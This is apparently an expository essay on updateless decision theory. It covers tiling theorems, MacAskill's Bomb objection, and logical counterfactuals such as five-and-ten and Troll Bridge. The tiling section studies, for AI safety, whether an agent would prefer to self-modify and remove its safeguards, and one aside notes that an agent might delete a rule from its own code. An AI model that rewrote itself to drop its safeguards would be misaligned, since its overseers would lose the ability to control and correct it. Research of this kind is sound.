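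Demski concedes that UDT has a drawback. An observation-calibrated decision problem gives the procedure its current beliefs but not the prior it would have had before the observation. CDT and EDT can work from current beliefs, though CDT also needs causal information. UDT needs a prior as well, so the designer has to supply one. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. Demski thinks this matters little if an agent already has a prior, but a lot if its basic concepts change over time. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* is more pessimistic and argues that agents which become updateless too early will not come to dominate.

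### Tiling theorems for UDT

Even if UDT performs well from a designer's viewpoint, an agent that uses it might still want to replace it. A decision theory tiles if an agent using it would want to keep it. Early research on tiling dealt with agents that act only on what they can prove, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but this did not by itself show that such agents tile. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives an argument for tiling that fails if the agent sometimes explores, because the agent then does not always take the action it rates highest. Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in August 2024 that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, so the claim that UDT tiles was only a conjecture.

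Seven months later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) published four theorems in *Understanding Trust*, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Their motive is AI safety, because a safeguard is of limited use if the system would prefer to remove it. In their framework, a self-modifying action changes certain entries in the agent's policy. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, as when a robot pretends to solder its own circuits. Any self-modifying policy therefore has an outwardly identical equivalent that contains the changed entries from the start and uses only the doubles.

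Theorem 1 concerns UDT1.1 and makes one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. It follows almost immediately that UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the equivalent policy without self-modification is just as good. The assumption excludes environments that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks, as well as self-modifications that help by reducing the computation an agent needs to think.

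Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 decides everything in one calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another. They want theorems that obey what they call the Vingean principle, under which an agent can trust a later self without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. UDT1.0 is a better candidate for such theorems because it chooses one action at a time.

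If Policy Fairness and a second assumption, Policy Coordination, both hold, UDT1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action (Theorem 2). Policy Coordination means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action for the same observation. It rules out traps like the $10 equilibrium in the game with prizes of $10 and $20. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent already approves of its own decisions.

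Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT1.0 from five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modifying action changes one entry in the policy, for a different observation, and cannot force a further self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modifying action is worth the same as its double would be if the policy already contained the changed entry.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** for any two observations, the agent expects at least as much value from knowing that its second action will be the one in the best pair as it would from knowing which action that is.
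- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the action which looks best for the second observation alone is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT1.0, though it may not know which actions this will lead to.

For the proof, suppose an agent that has observed o considers a self-modifying action m, which would make it do b if it observes o′. Let n be the harmless double of m.

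1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth exactly as much as doing n on o, given that the agent will do b on o′.
2. That is at most the value of the best pair of actions for o and o′ in which the action on o is not self-modifying.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the value of that pair is at most what the agent expects from its best ordinary action on o, given that on o′ it will do whatever belongs to the best pair.
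4. By Action Coordination, it can replace "whatever belongs to the best pair" with "whatever looks best on o′ alone".
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is already certain that it will do that on o′, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of its best ordinary action on o.

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action. The agent never needs to work out what it will do on o′.

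The game with the $10 and $20 prizes shows why the proof needs Action Coordination. A UDT1.0 agent caught in the trap expects at most $10. If it saw heads and could both ask for $20 and rewrite itself to ask for $20 on tails, it would expect $20 from doing so, and would therefore choose to self-modify.

Theorem 4, an earlier version that Demski and colleagues put in an appendix, keeps the first two assumptions and the last. It replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with a similar assumption about choosing one action at a time. Its coordination assumption is also stronger, requiring the agent to be certain that learning what it does on one observation would not change which action is best on another. This coordination assumption fails in the game with the prizes, whatever the agent expects its other self to do.

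All four theorems show only that UDT does not strictly prefer to change itself. It could still do so when it is indifferent. The theorems also do not prove the self-modification argument's conclusion that every stable agent must be updateless.

### The assumptions in dispute

Fine-Grained Fairness rules out cases like Finnveden's, in which Alice's decision to build an agent that refuses and the agent's own decision to refuse lead to the same behaviour but are correlated with different things. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader extended Finnveden's argument to updateless agents and concluded that the tiling conjecture was probably false. A person deciding how to program an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people and other evolved species, while a superintelligence facing the same choice a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences.

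Demski replied that the useful question is when a theory tiles, since any tiling result depends on assumptions. He thought an early rewrite and a later decision differ in how an agent thinks rather than in what it does. The reader agreed that assuming this difference away would probably defeat the counterexample, but thought the assumption was too large for practical use. Demski was willing to count it as a success if UDT failed to tile without the assumption but still chose a reasonable successor.

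Faith in Joint Argmax also requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later action will be, even if it doesn't know which action it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They conjecture that a version of UDT1.0 could tile with more realistic limits on computation, but have not proved it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript, relaxes the assumption by letting the agent underestimate the value by some amount ε. The error passes through the proof unchanged, so self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε.

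## Does the theory give bad advice when the stakes are extreme?

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows the best policy loses at most $100. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill constructed a case in which following the best policy can kill the agent. MacAskill was criticizing FDT, but UDT recommends the same choice, and UDT's defenders have replied on behalf of both theories.

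### The Bomb case

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it expected the agent to take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never again face a predicted choice, so it has no reputation to protect.

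Suppose the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and that the agent takes the left box for free if it is empty. Let V be the dollar value the agent places on its life.

| Policy on seeing the bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor errs (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take left | No bomb; agent loses nothing | Bomb; agent dies, losing V | V × 10⁻²⁴ |
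| Take right | Bomb; agent pays $100 | No bomb; agent loses nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking left is therefore ex ante optimal unless V is more than about $10²⁶. Someone who would pay at most $100 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death values her life at $100 million, which is below that threshold by a factor of 10¹⁸.

Once the agent has seen the bomb, the predictor's accuracy no longer affects an updateful calculation. Taking left loses V and taking right costs $100, so causal and evidential agents take right. UDT recommends the left box, although taking it means near-certain death.

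That verdict depends on a detail that MacAskill left open. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Dai asked what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty left-hand box, it takes that box, and the predictor plants no bomb. A real agent that sees a bomb can then infer that the predictor has made its one mistake in 10²⁴. The real agent's response to a bomb doesn't affect what the simulated agent did when it saw an empty box, so UDT tells the real agent to take the right-hand box.

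The conflict arises only if the simulation also sees a bomb. Dai thought the objection then succeeds against UDT as a theory for human beings. A person who cares only about herself can reason that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and that taking left will kill her if she is real. UDT cannot represent this reasoning because it leaves out indexical values. A reader pointed out that before opening her eyes, even she would want to bind herself to take left. Dai agreed, but had no answer to someone who replies that she never did bind herself.

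### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill objects that taking left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what utility each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. One might object that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

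UDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs in Bomb and in other problems. The hitchhiker at the cash machine, the agent that sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box, and the agent that Omega asks for $100 after tails all know exactly what each option would yield. In each case, UDT recommends the option that yields less. Anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must reject UDT in those cases too, and Bomb differs only in that the loss is larger.

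Demski replied to MacAskill that we should measure performance from the prior that defines the problem. By that standard, an agent that takes left and burns is like a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and the loss doesn't show that the bet was bad. This is a fair defence of the policy, but the comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already lost his stake, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still save its life by paying $100.

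Demski also stressed how improbable the situation is. As the problem is described, an agent that takes left will almost never see a bomb, so this outcome gets almost no weight when the agent chooses a policy. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, answers that rarity is irrelevant because the agent knows it is in the rare case.

Another example from the same post does not rely on rarity. While everyone in the world is in a deep sleep, a predictor guesses whether you would painfully cut off your leg thirty years after waking, for no further benefit. The predictor is 99.9% accurate and wakes you only if it predicts that you would. If waking is worth W to you and losing the leg reduces that value by L, the policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and the policy of refusing is worth 0.001 × W. Judged from the prior, cutting is better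 as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W.

An agent with the cutting policy wakes 999 times in 1,000 and loses its leg every time it does. Defenders of the policy therefore can't say that the agent will almost never lose its leg. The problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. In Bomb, the rarity of the bad outcome explains why the policy's expected loss is so small, but the argument for carrying out the policy rests on the claim that it should be judged from the prior.

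### A good disposition or a rational act?

MacAskill accepts that a good disposition can lead to an irrational act, as do the causal decision theorists who would cultivate a disposition to take one box. He proposes "Global CDT", which applies causal decision theory separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act for someone whose cooperative character is the right one to have. Such a character might be right because, for instance, other people can tell what sort of person one is.

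Demski answered that the self-modification argument against CDT still stands when the two are separated. That reply fits Bomb poorly, because the predictor is long dead, so a causal agent can no longer affect the prediction by changing its disposition.

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) that an agent that binds itself in advance turns its later self into an automaton, which carries out the plan without deciding anything. A rational agent that had bound itself to take one box in Newcomb's problem would take one box, but would not be rationally choosing it at the time. On this view, a person who had bound herself to take the left box might burn without ever having made an irrational choice, though she would not have made a rational one in front of the bomb either.

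In July 2026 a LessWrong contributor built on this distinction. Everyone agrees that an agent should commit itself in advance if doing so will bring better results. It could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The contributor suggested calling the study of what this commitment covers "commitment theory" and leaving decision theory to study which acts are rational. An agent that has made the commitment takes the left box out of loyalty to its past self, while admitting that the right box would now serve it better. The proposal keeps FDT's recommendations but drops the claim that burning to death is rational in the usual sense.

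This makes the behaviour easier to understand, since people do keep promises they would now be better off breaking. But it applies only to agents that have made the commitment. The same contributor acknowledged this in a later post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), with the example of an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it exists, before it can commit to anything. The post argues that telling this AI to refuse requires metaphysical claims, for example that it might be inside an abstract computation, and that FDT's supporters should state such claims openly.

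A reader objected that poker players follow strategies that sometimes require folding a hand they would do better to raise, and nobody thinks this requires metaphysics. The contributor replied that poker players usually play many hands, so they have ordinary causal reasons to be unpredictable. The two sides still disagreed about a single hand against a stranger one will never meet again, just as they do about Bomb.

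### Which standard should decide?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents achieve more utility than their rivals. MacAskill found several standards behind this claim, including the utility an agent gains over its lifetime, its average utility if it faces one problem repeatedly, and the utility it would get in other worlds. If the standard is lifetime utility, the best procedure depends on the world. In a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, an agent would do better to follow another procedure. The tiling theorems exclude such worlds by assumption, but MacAskill objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had not defined which problems count as fair.

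In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) and the discussion below it, Schwarz proposed a different standard, which judges a theory by its results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. Under FDT, you should refuse because a person who refuses would probably not have been blackmailed. Schwarz called this "insane" because avoiding blackmail is no longer one of your options. Among people who face the demand, those who pay do far better. Schwarz granted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and admitted that he could not prove his standard was the right one.

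Schwarz's standard starts from the blackmail, so it gives a policy no credit for avoiding blackmail, while Demski's gives that credit because it starts from the prior. Each standard favours the theory that its supporter already accepts, so neither can serve as neutral evidence. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) summarises the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy". The post recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack by criminals who target only firms that they expect to pay. A firm that always refuses will seldom be attacked, but it loses its data if the criminals misjudge it. In the post's version, unlike MacAskill's, the criminals lose out if the firm refuses.

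Schwarz also challenged the claim that one-boxers, judged as a type of agent, do better than two-boxers. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects you to take two boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing if it expects you to take one. You may also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Everyone takes both boxes, but one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000.

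UDT1.1 can take both problems into account. Suppose that the predictors are infallible and that the prior gives probability r to Newcomb's Revenge and 1 − r to the original problem. The two policies for the original problem are then worth:

- One box: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + r × $1,000
- Two boxes: (1 − r) × $1,000 + r × $1,001,000

An updateless agent takes one box only if r is below about 0.49975, which means it must consider the original problem at least slightly more likely than the reversed one. A reader of Schwarz's post argued that the original is far more likely, because people often decide whether to trust someone by judging their character. Schwarz replied that real people also care about others, integrity and reputation, which gives them ordinary reasons to be trustworthy. He had made a similar point about blackmail. A causal agent with enough pride would rather expose the blackmailer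 than pay, so designers can make an agent resist blackmail by changing what it wants.

### The sandwich test

MacAskill also tried to show that the prior-based standard fails in everyday life. Suppose I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado has the higher expected utility under my prior, even though I should obviously choose hummus.

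Demski answered that the agent uses the prior to rank policies, and a policy can prescribe a different sandwich for each result of the tasting. Suppose the prior gives a 70% chance that I will prefer avocado, and the sandwich I prefer is worth 10 while the other is worth 4.

| Policy | Expected utility from the prior |
|---|---|
| Always avocado | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Always hummus | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 |
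| Whichever I prefer after tasting | 10 |

UDT picks the third policy and eats the hummus, just as a policy can prescribe the umbrella for dark skies only.

MacAskill's objection rests on a mistake about what the theory recommends, which arithmetic can correct. The disagreement over Bomb is different, because both sides can accept every number in the table and still differ over whether the branches without a bomb should count. Some defenders also make mistakes that can be corrected. One of Schwarz's readers argued that an agent which refuses blackmail can't be blackmailed, so its losses are impossible. That holds only if the blackmailer is infallible, and Schwarz stipulated that his was not.

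### What large stakes do not imply

Updateless agents do not refuse all blackmail or disregard danger. In Schwarz's example, suppose that ruin would cost $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers at the same rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, the policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000 and the policy of paying has an expected cost of just under $1, so UDT pays. Refusing is better only if the rate is below about one in a million.

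The verdict in Bomb is just as sensitive. If the agent values its life at $10 million, under UDT it should take the right box unless the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. One reader of MacAskill's essay remarked that someone who sees the bomb is more likely to have been misinformed about the predictor than to have seen a rare error. If the agent's prior probability that the bomb would be there whatever it chose is more than 1 in 100,000, it should again take the right box. A realistic updateless agent would therefore probably pay the $100. MacAskill's case avoids this by stipulating both the error rate and the agent's confidence in it.

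Nor does updatelessness require an agent to be neutral about financial risk. None of these writers works through the example of an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. If it has W dollars when it faces counterfactual mugging, and Omega never errs, the policy of paying leaves it with W − 100 after tails and W + 10,000 after heads. It is indifferent when

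½ log(W − 100) + ½ log(W + 10,000) = log W

which is the same as

(W − 100)(W + 10,000) = W²

This simplifies to 9,900W = 1,000,000, so the agent should pay only if its wealth exceeds about $101.01. If the $100 balance in Dai's version were all the agent owned, it would refuse, because paying would leave it with nothing. At these odds, a logarithmic agent accepts any demand for less than 99% of its wealth.

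The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so such an agent rejects any policy with even a tiny chance of leaving it with nothing. If it regards death the same way, it takes the right box in Bomb however reliable the predictor is. It would also have to give up almost everything it owned to avoid the slightest risk of death, which hardly anyone does. *Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* objects to thought experiments like Bomb because lopsided stakes tempt people to choose the safe option out of fear. Some readers who take the right box may also be rejecting the dollar value the calculation puts on a life, rather than the practice of judging policies from the prior.

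### Does the theory have a definite verdict?

MacAskill's other objections concern what FDT means by a prediction that depends on the agent's algorithm. In Bomb the predictor runs a simulation, but a predictor could do better than chance in other ways. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, it could ask where the agent came from. FDT would probably treat this as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, although the intuition for taking one box does not seem to depend on how the predictor works. MacAskill adds that if one gradually turned a crude physical mechanism into a full simulation, FDT's recommendation would have to change at some arbitrary point.

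He also doubts there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. Whether the two compute the same sums depends on what the minus sign means in that country.

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* suggests a practical test. An agent should treat another process as running its own algorithm if it can find a mapping between their inputs and outputs, check that the mapping holds, and gain by acting on it. Otherwise it should follow causal decision theory. The two calculators pass the test as equivalent once we relabel the signs. The predictor that asks about nationality fails because no choice the agent makes would change the agent's nationality, so the agent takes both boxes. We should therefore expect an agent to switch answers when such a mapping becomes available, though two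 agents may give different answers because one is better at finding mappings.

Demski conceded that defining logical counterfactuals is a serious problem, but doubted that any rival theory could avoid it. UDT has this problem because its mathematical intuition has to calculate what the simulation does if the agent takes the left box.

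## Can the consequences of a choice be found by searching for proofs?

Dai left the "mathematical intuition" unspecified. The simplest way to specify it is to have the agent search for proofs. The agent has its own source code and the world program's, so it can look for proofs of sentences like "if I output a, the world program returns u", then output the a with the highest u. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev developed this idea with Nesov in 2011. Their agents usually search for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also describe what programs do.

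As Soares and Fallenstein point out, nobody has to tell such an agent where its copies and predictors are, because a proof of what follows from an output must account for the output's effects on them. If the outputs are whole policies, the agent is a version of UDT1.1. But the approach has problems even when the agent makes a single choice and observes nothing.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that works like this:

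```
agent():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if agent() is 5 then world() is x, and
         if agent() is 10 then world() is y"
    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds one with x greater than y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

The world program returns whatever amount the agent takes. If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

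The problem starts with how logic defines "if". "If X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5, every sentence that begins "if the agent takes the $10" is true, including "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing".

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this oddity a problem. By the theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P", then PA proves P. PA therefore proves "if P is provable in PA, then P" only for sentences P that it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

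Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 2 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can prove this conditional.
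6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid. PA also proves that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10, and the two results together show only that the agent doesn't take it. Researchers call proofs like the one of P "spurious". Limiting the length of the search doesn't rule them out. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem, under which a self-fulfilling sentence of this kind has a proof within the limit once the limit is high enough.

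The program above treats the two actions unequally, because it takes the $10 only by default. An agent could instead try the shortest proofs first and act on what they established about both actions. It would then take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But Slepnev described how this could go wrong in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays the $10. A genuine proof has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can ignore it, so the agent may find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof. It is therefore not enough for the agent's source of proofs to guarantee that they are valid.

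The difficulty remains if an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Some doubt about its own hardware would make the probability defined, but not necessarily sensible. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It associates turning right with the other bad effects of that damage, so it always turns left, even if the right-hand path is better.

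### Taking any action one can prove one won't take

Nesov's remedy is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent of Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies it before doing anything else:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

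If everything PA proves is true, the agent never acts on the first step. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would take such an action, and PA would have proved something false. This also rules out spurious proofs, because if PA proved two different payoffs for one action, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the world calls the agent's code once to fill the opaque box and again to carry out the choice. PA proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes one.

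No ordinary program can follow these steps, because the agent has to know when no proof exists, and an unlimited search for a nonexistent proof never ends. Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. The agent can find out whether a proof exists by asking the oracle whether a program that searches for it will stop. An earlier model limited the length of proofs instead, but Slepnev objected that nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be. Soares and Fallenstein accept the oracle because they want a definition of the best choice rather than a program that someone could run.

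The order in which the agent searches can determine whether a spurious proof misleads it. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that tries the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. The agent always records either the true payoff or the one it tried first. Suppose it first tries $0 for taking the $10 bill and $5 for taking the $5 bill. If PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then PA also proves any sentence about what happens if it takes the $10, so the agent records $0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent takes the $5. If the agent had first tried $10 for the $10 bill, a spurious proof could only have led it to record the correct amount.

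Benson-Tilsen proved that the only searches that guarantee the best action, whatever the payoffs are, are those that begin with the highest possible payoff for every action. This amounts to playing chicken, because if PA ruled out an action, the agent would record the maximum payoff for that action and so take it.

Benson-Tilsen observes that the rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that the agent might delete the rule if it could edit its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent could take any action it thought had zero probability, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

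It also protects the agent only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, so PA also proves "if the program outputs Med, it gets 3". A search that starts from the highest value may then name Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if this program "chose" High, or whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent.

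### Modal UDT and its optimality result

Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), also recast the oracle agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. Provability logic treats "PA proves X" as an operator, written □X. The agent's action and the world's outcome become formulas that refer to each other. The agent's formula may mention the world only inside a □, because the agent reasons about the world without running it. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the two formulas have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, which a finite calculation can find without an oracle.

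The resulting agent, modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and checks each action in turn for every outcome. It takes the first action for which □(action → outcome) holds, or a default action if there is none.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares this agent with any rival theory that provability logic can express. Modal UDT does at least as well as the rival on a decision problem if two conditions hold:

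- **The problem is provably extensional.** One can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.
- **Modal UDT has suitable axioms.** They are true, and they are strong enough to prove what the rival does in this problem and what outcome it gets.

Suppose the rival takes action i and gets outcome j. By the first condition, modal UDT can prove that it would also get j by taking i. Its search therefore stops at this pair or at an earlier one, and every earlier pair has an outcome at least as good. Because the axioms are true, modal UDT gets the outcome it has proved. For any given problem and rival, adding a sufficiently strong axiom about the consistency of PA is enough.

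The first condition holds if the world program only runs the agent, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. It can fail if a predictor reasons about the agent instead. Suppose one world gives a good outcome only if PA proves that the agent does a, and another only if PA proves that the agent does b. A program that always does the required action wins in either world, but no modal agent, which acts on what PA proves, wins in both. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the agent would do the same thing in both worlds. For the agent to win in both, PA would have to prove that it acts differently in them. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

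Even in a provably extensional problem, a given agent can fail to get the best outcome. For any decision theory, one can construct an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what the theory would choose in it. An agent that makes the same choice as the theory gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that makes a different choice gets the best. The reward depends only on the action, so the problem is fair in the sense that the optimality result requires. Yet the targeted theory does worse than a trivial program that always takes another action. Randomising doesn't solve this. If there are three options and the best outcome is assigned to the option that the theory is least likely to choose, the theory gets that outcome at most a third of the time.

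The evil problems don't contradict the optimality result, which allows a different set of axioms for each problem. Modal UDT with stronger axioms is a different agent and can succeed on the weaker agent's evil problem, but it has an evil problem of its own. So no single agent is best on every fair problem. Whether this counts against an agent depends on whether we compare it with other programs or with its own other choices. Other programs do better on its evil problem, but the agent could not have done better by choosing differently, because the problem would have matched any choice it made.

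### Troll Bridge

The rule against proving one's own action leads to a different kind of failure. Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes it and credits the results to the researcher Sam Eisenstat. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. PA is almost certainly consistent, so the agent could cross safely.

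The agent here takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves Q, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, it crosses only if PA proves a better payoff for crossing than −10. So PA proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can also verify that the agent does cross, so PA is inconsistent.
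4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves Q, Q is true. PA can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q, and the agent does not cross.

The decision not to cross is defensible. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on proof can't show that the bridge is safe. But the agent seems wrong to be certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

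An agent that uses probabilities also makes the wrong decision. Suppose it is certain of everything it can prove, takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. If the agent were 99% sure this would not happen, it ought to value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But if it could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only because of the rule, and the bridge would then blow up, making the proof's conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so the agent values crossing at −10 and does not cross. It would do the same if the explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion.

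Demski argues that the agent need not know every logical truth for this to happen, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds. Forcing the agent to cross at random now and then doesn't help if the troll punishes random crossings too. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent using it may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, then discover the argument and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards doesn't have this problem. If it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it keeps crossing.

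Some readers were not convinced that the agent reasons badly. They argued that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and hence that PA is consistent, which PA can prove only if it is inconsistent. Demski replied that a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad person would make it, before working out where it leads, may miss a good move. An observer who saw the agent step onto the bridge could reasonably draw the readers' inference, but the agent needs to know what crossing would cause rather than what it would reveal. An evidential agent makes the same mistake when it refuses to smoke because smoking would reveal a lesion, and Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

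### What logical counterfactuals must deliver

To choose well, then, an agent needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if its program returned an output that it doesn't actually return. The five-and-ten problem shows that the agent needs such beliefs even about actions it can prove it won't take.

The proofs must also run from the decision to its effects. Eisenstat made this point in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, using a forerunner of Troll Bridge. One action is worth 5, and the second is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes the second action only if it finds a proof that doing so yields 10. PA proves that the second action would yield 0, but only by inferring from the action that the agent's search succeeded. The inference is valid, but it goes from an effect back to its cause. Causal decision theory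 avoids such reasoning by cutting the links between an act and its causes, and nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

The example also refuted Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that a real consequence of an action has a much shorter proof than an accidental one. If the agent searches for proofs up to length n, the proof that the second action yields 0 is about log n long. Any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take the action. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a different measure, but that failed on another counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* derives well-defined answers about impossible worlds from proof length, but these proposals give no reason to trust the answers.

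Cutting too many links would lead back to causal decision theory. The agent has to keep the links through which its output determines the results of other computations, and drop those that only reveal why it would have produced that output. Soares and Fallenstein say it is unclear which laws of logic should fail in such a hypothetical, or even whether the question has a meaningful answer.

Experience is only a partial guide to the consequences of a choice. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a person who occasionally acts at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it. The person would be wrong to conclude from this that stealing is worthwhile, because the interviewer would not hire someone disposed to steal.

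In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed two constraints. The agent must be right about the consequences of the action it actually takes. Its counterfactual expectations must also equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise someone could offer it bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that uses only conditional expectations fails on Troll Bridge, so Demski suggested calculating the counterfactual ones separately. The two would agree in reality but could differ inside a hypothetical. An agent that supposed it had proved crossing to be disastrous could then still value crossing highly, and cross for that reason. The argument could no longer show that the agent crosses only for a dumb reason, so it would fail before Löb's theorem applied.

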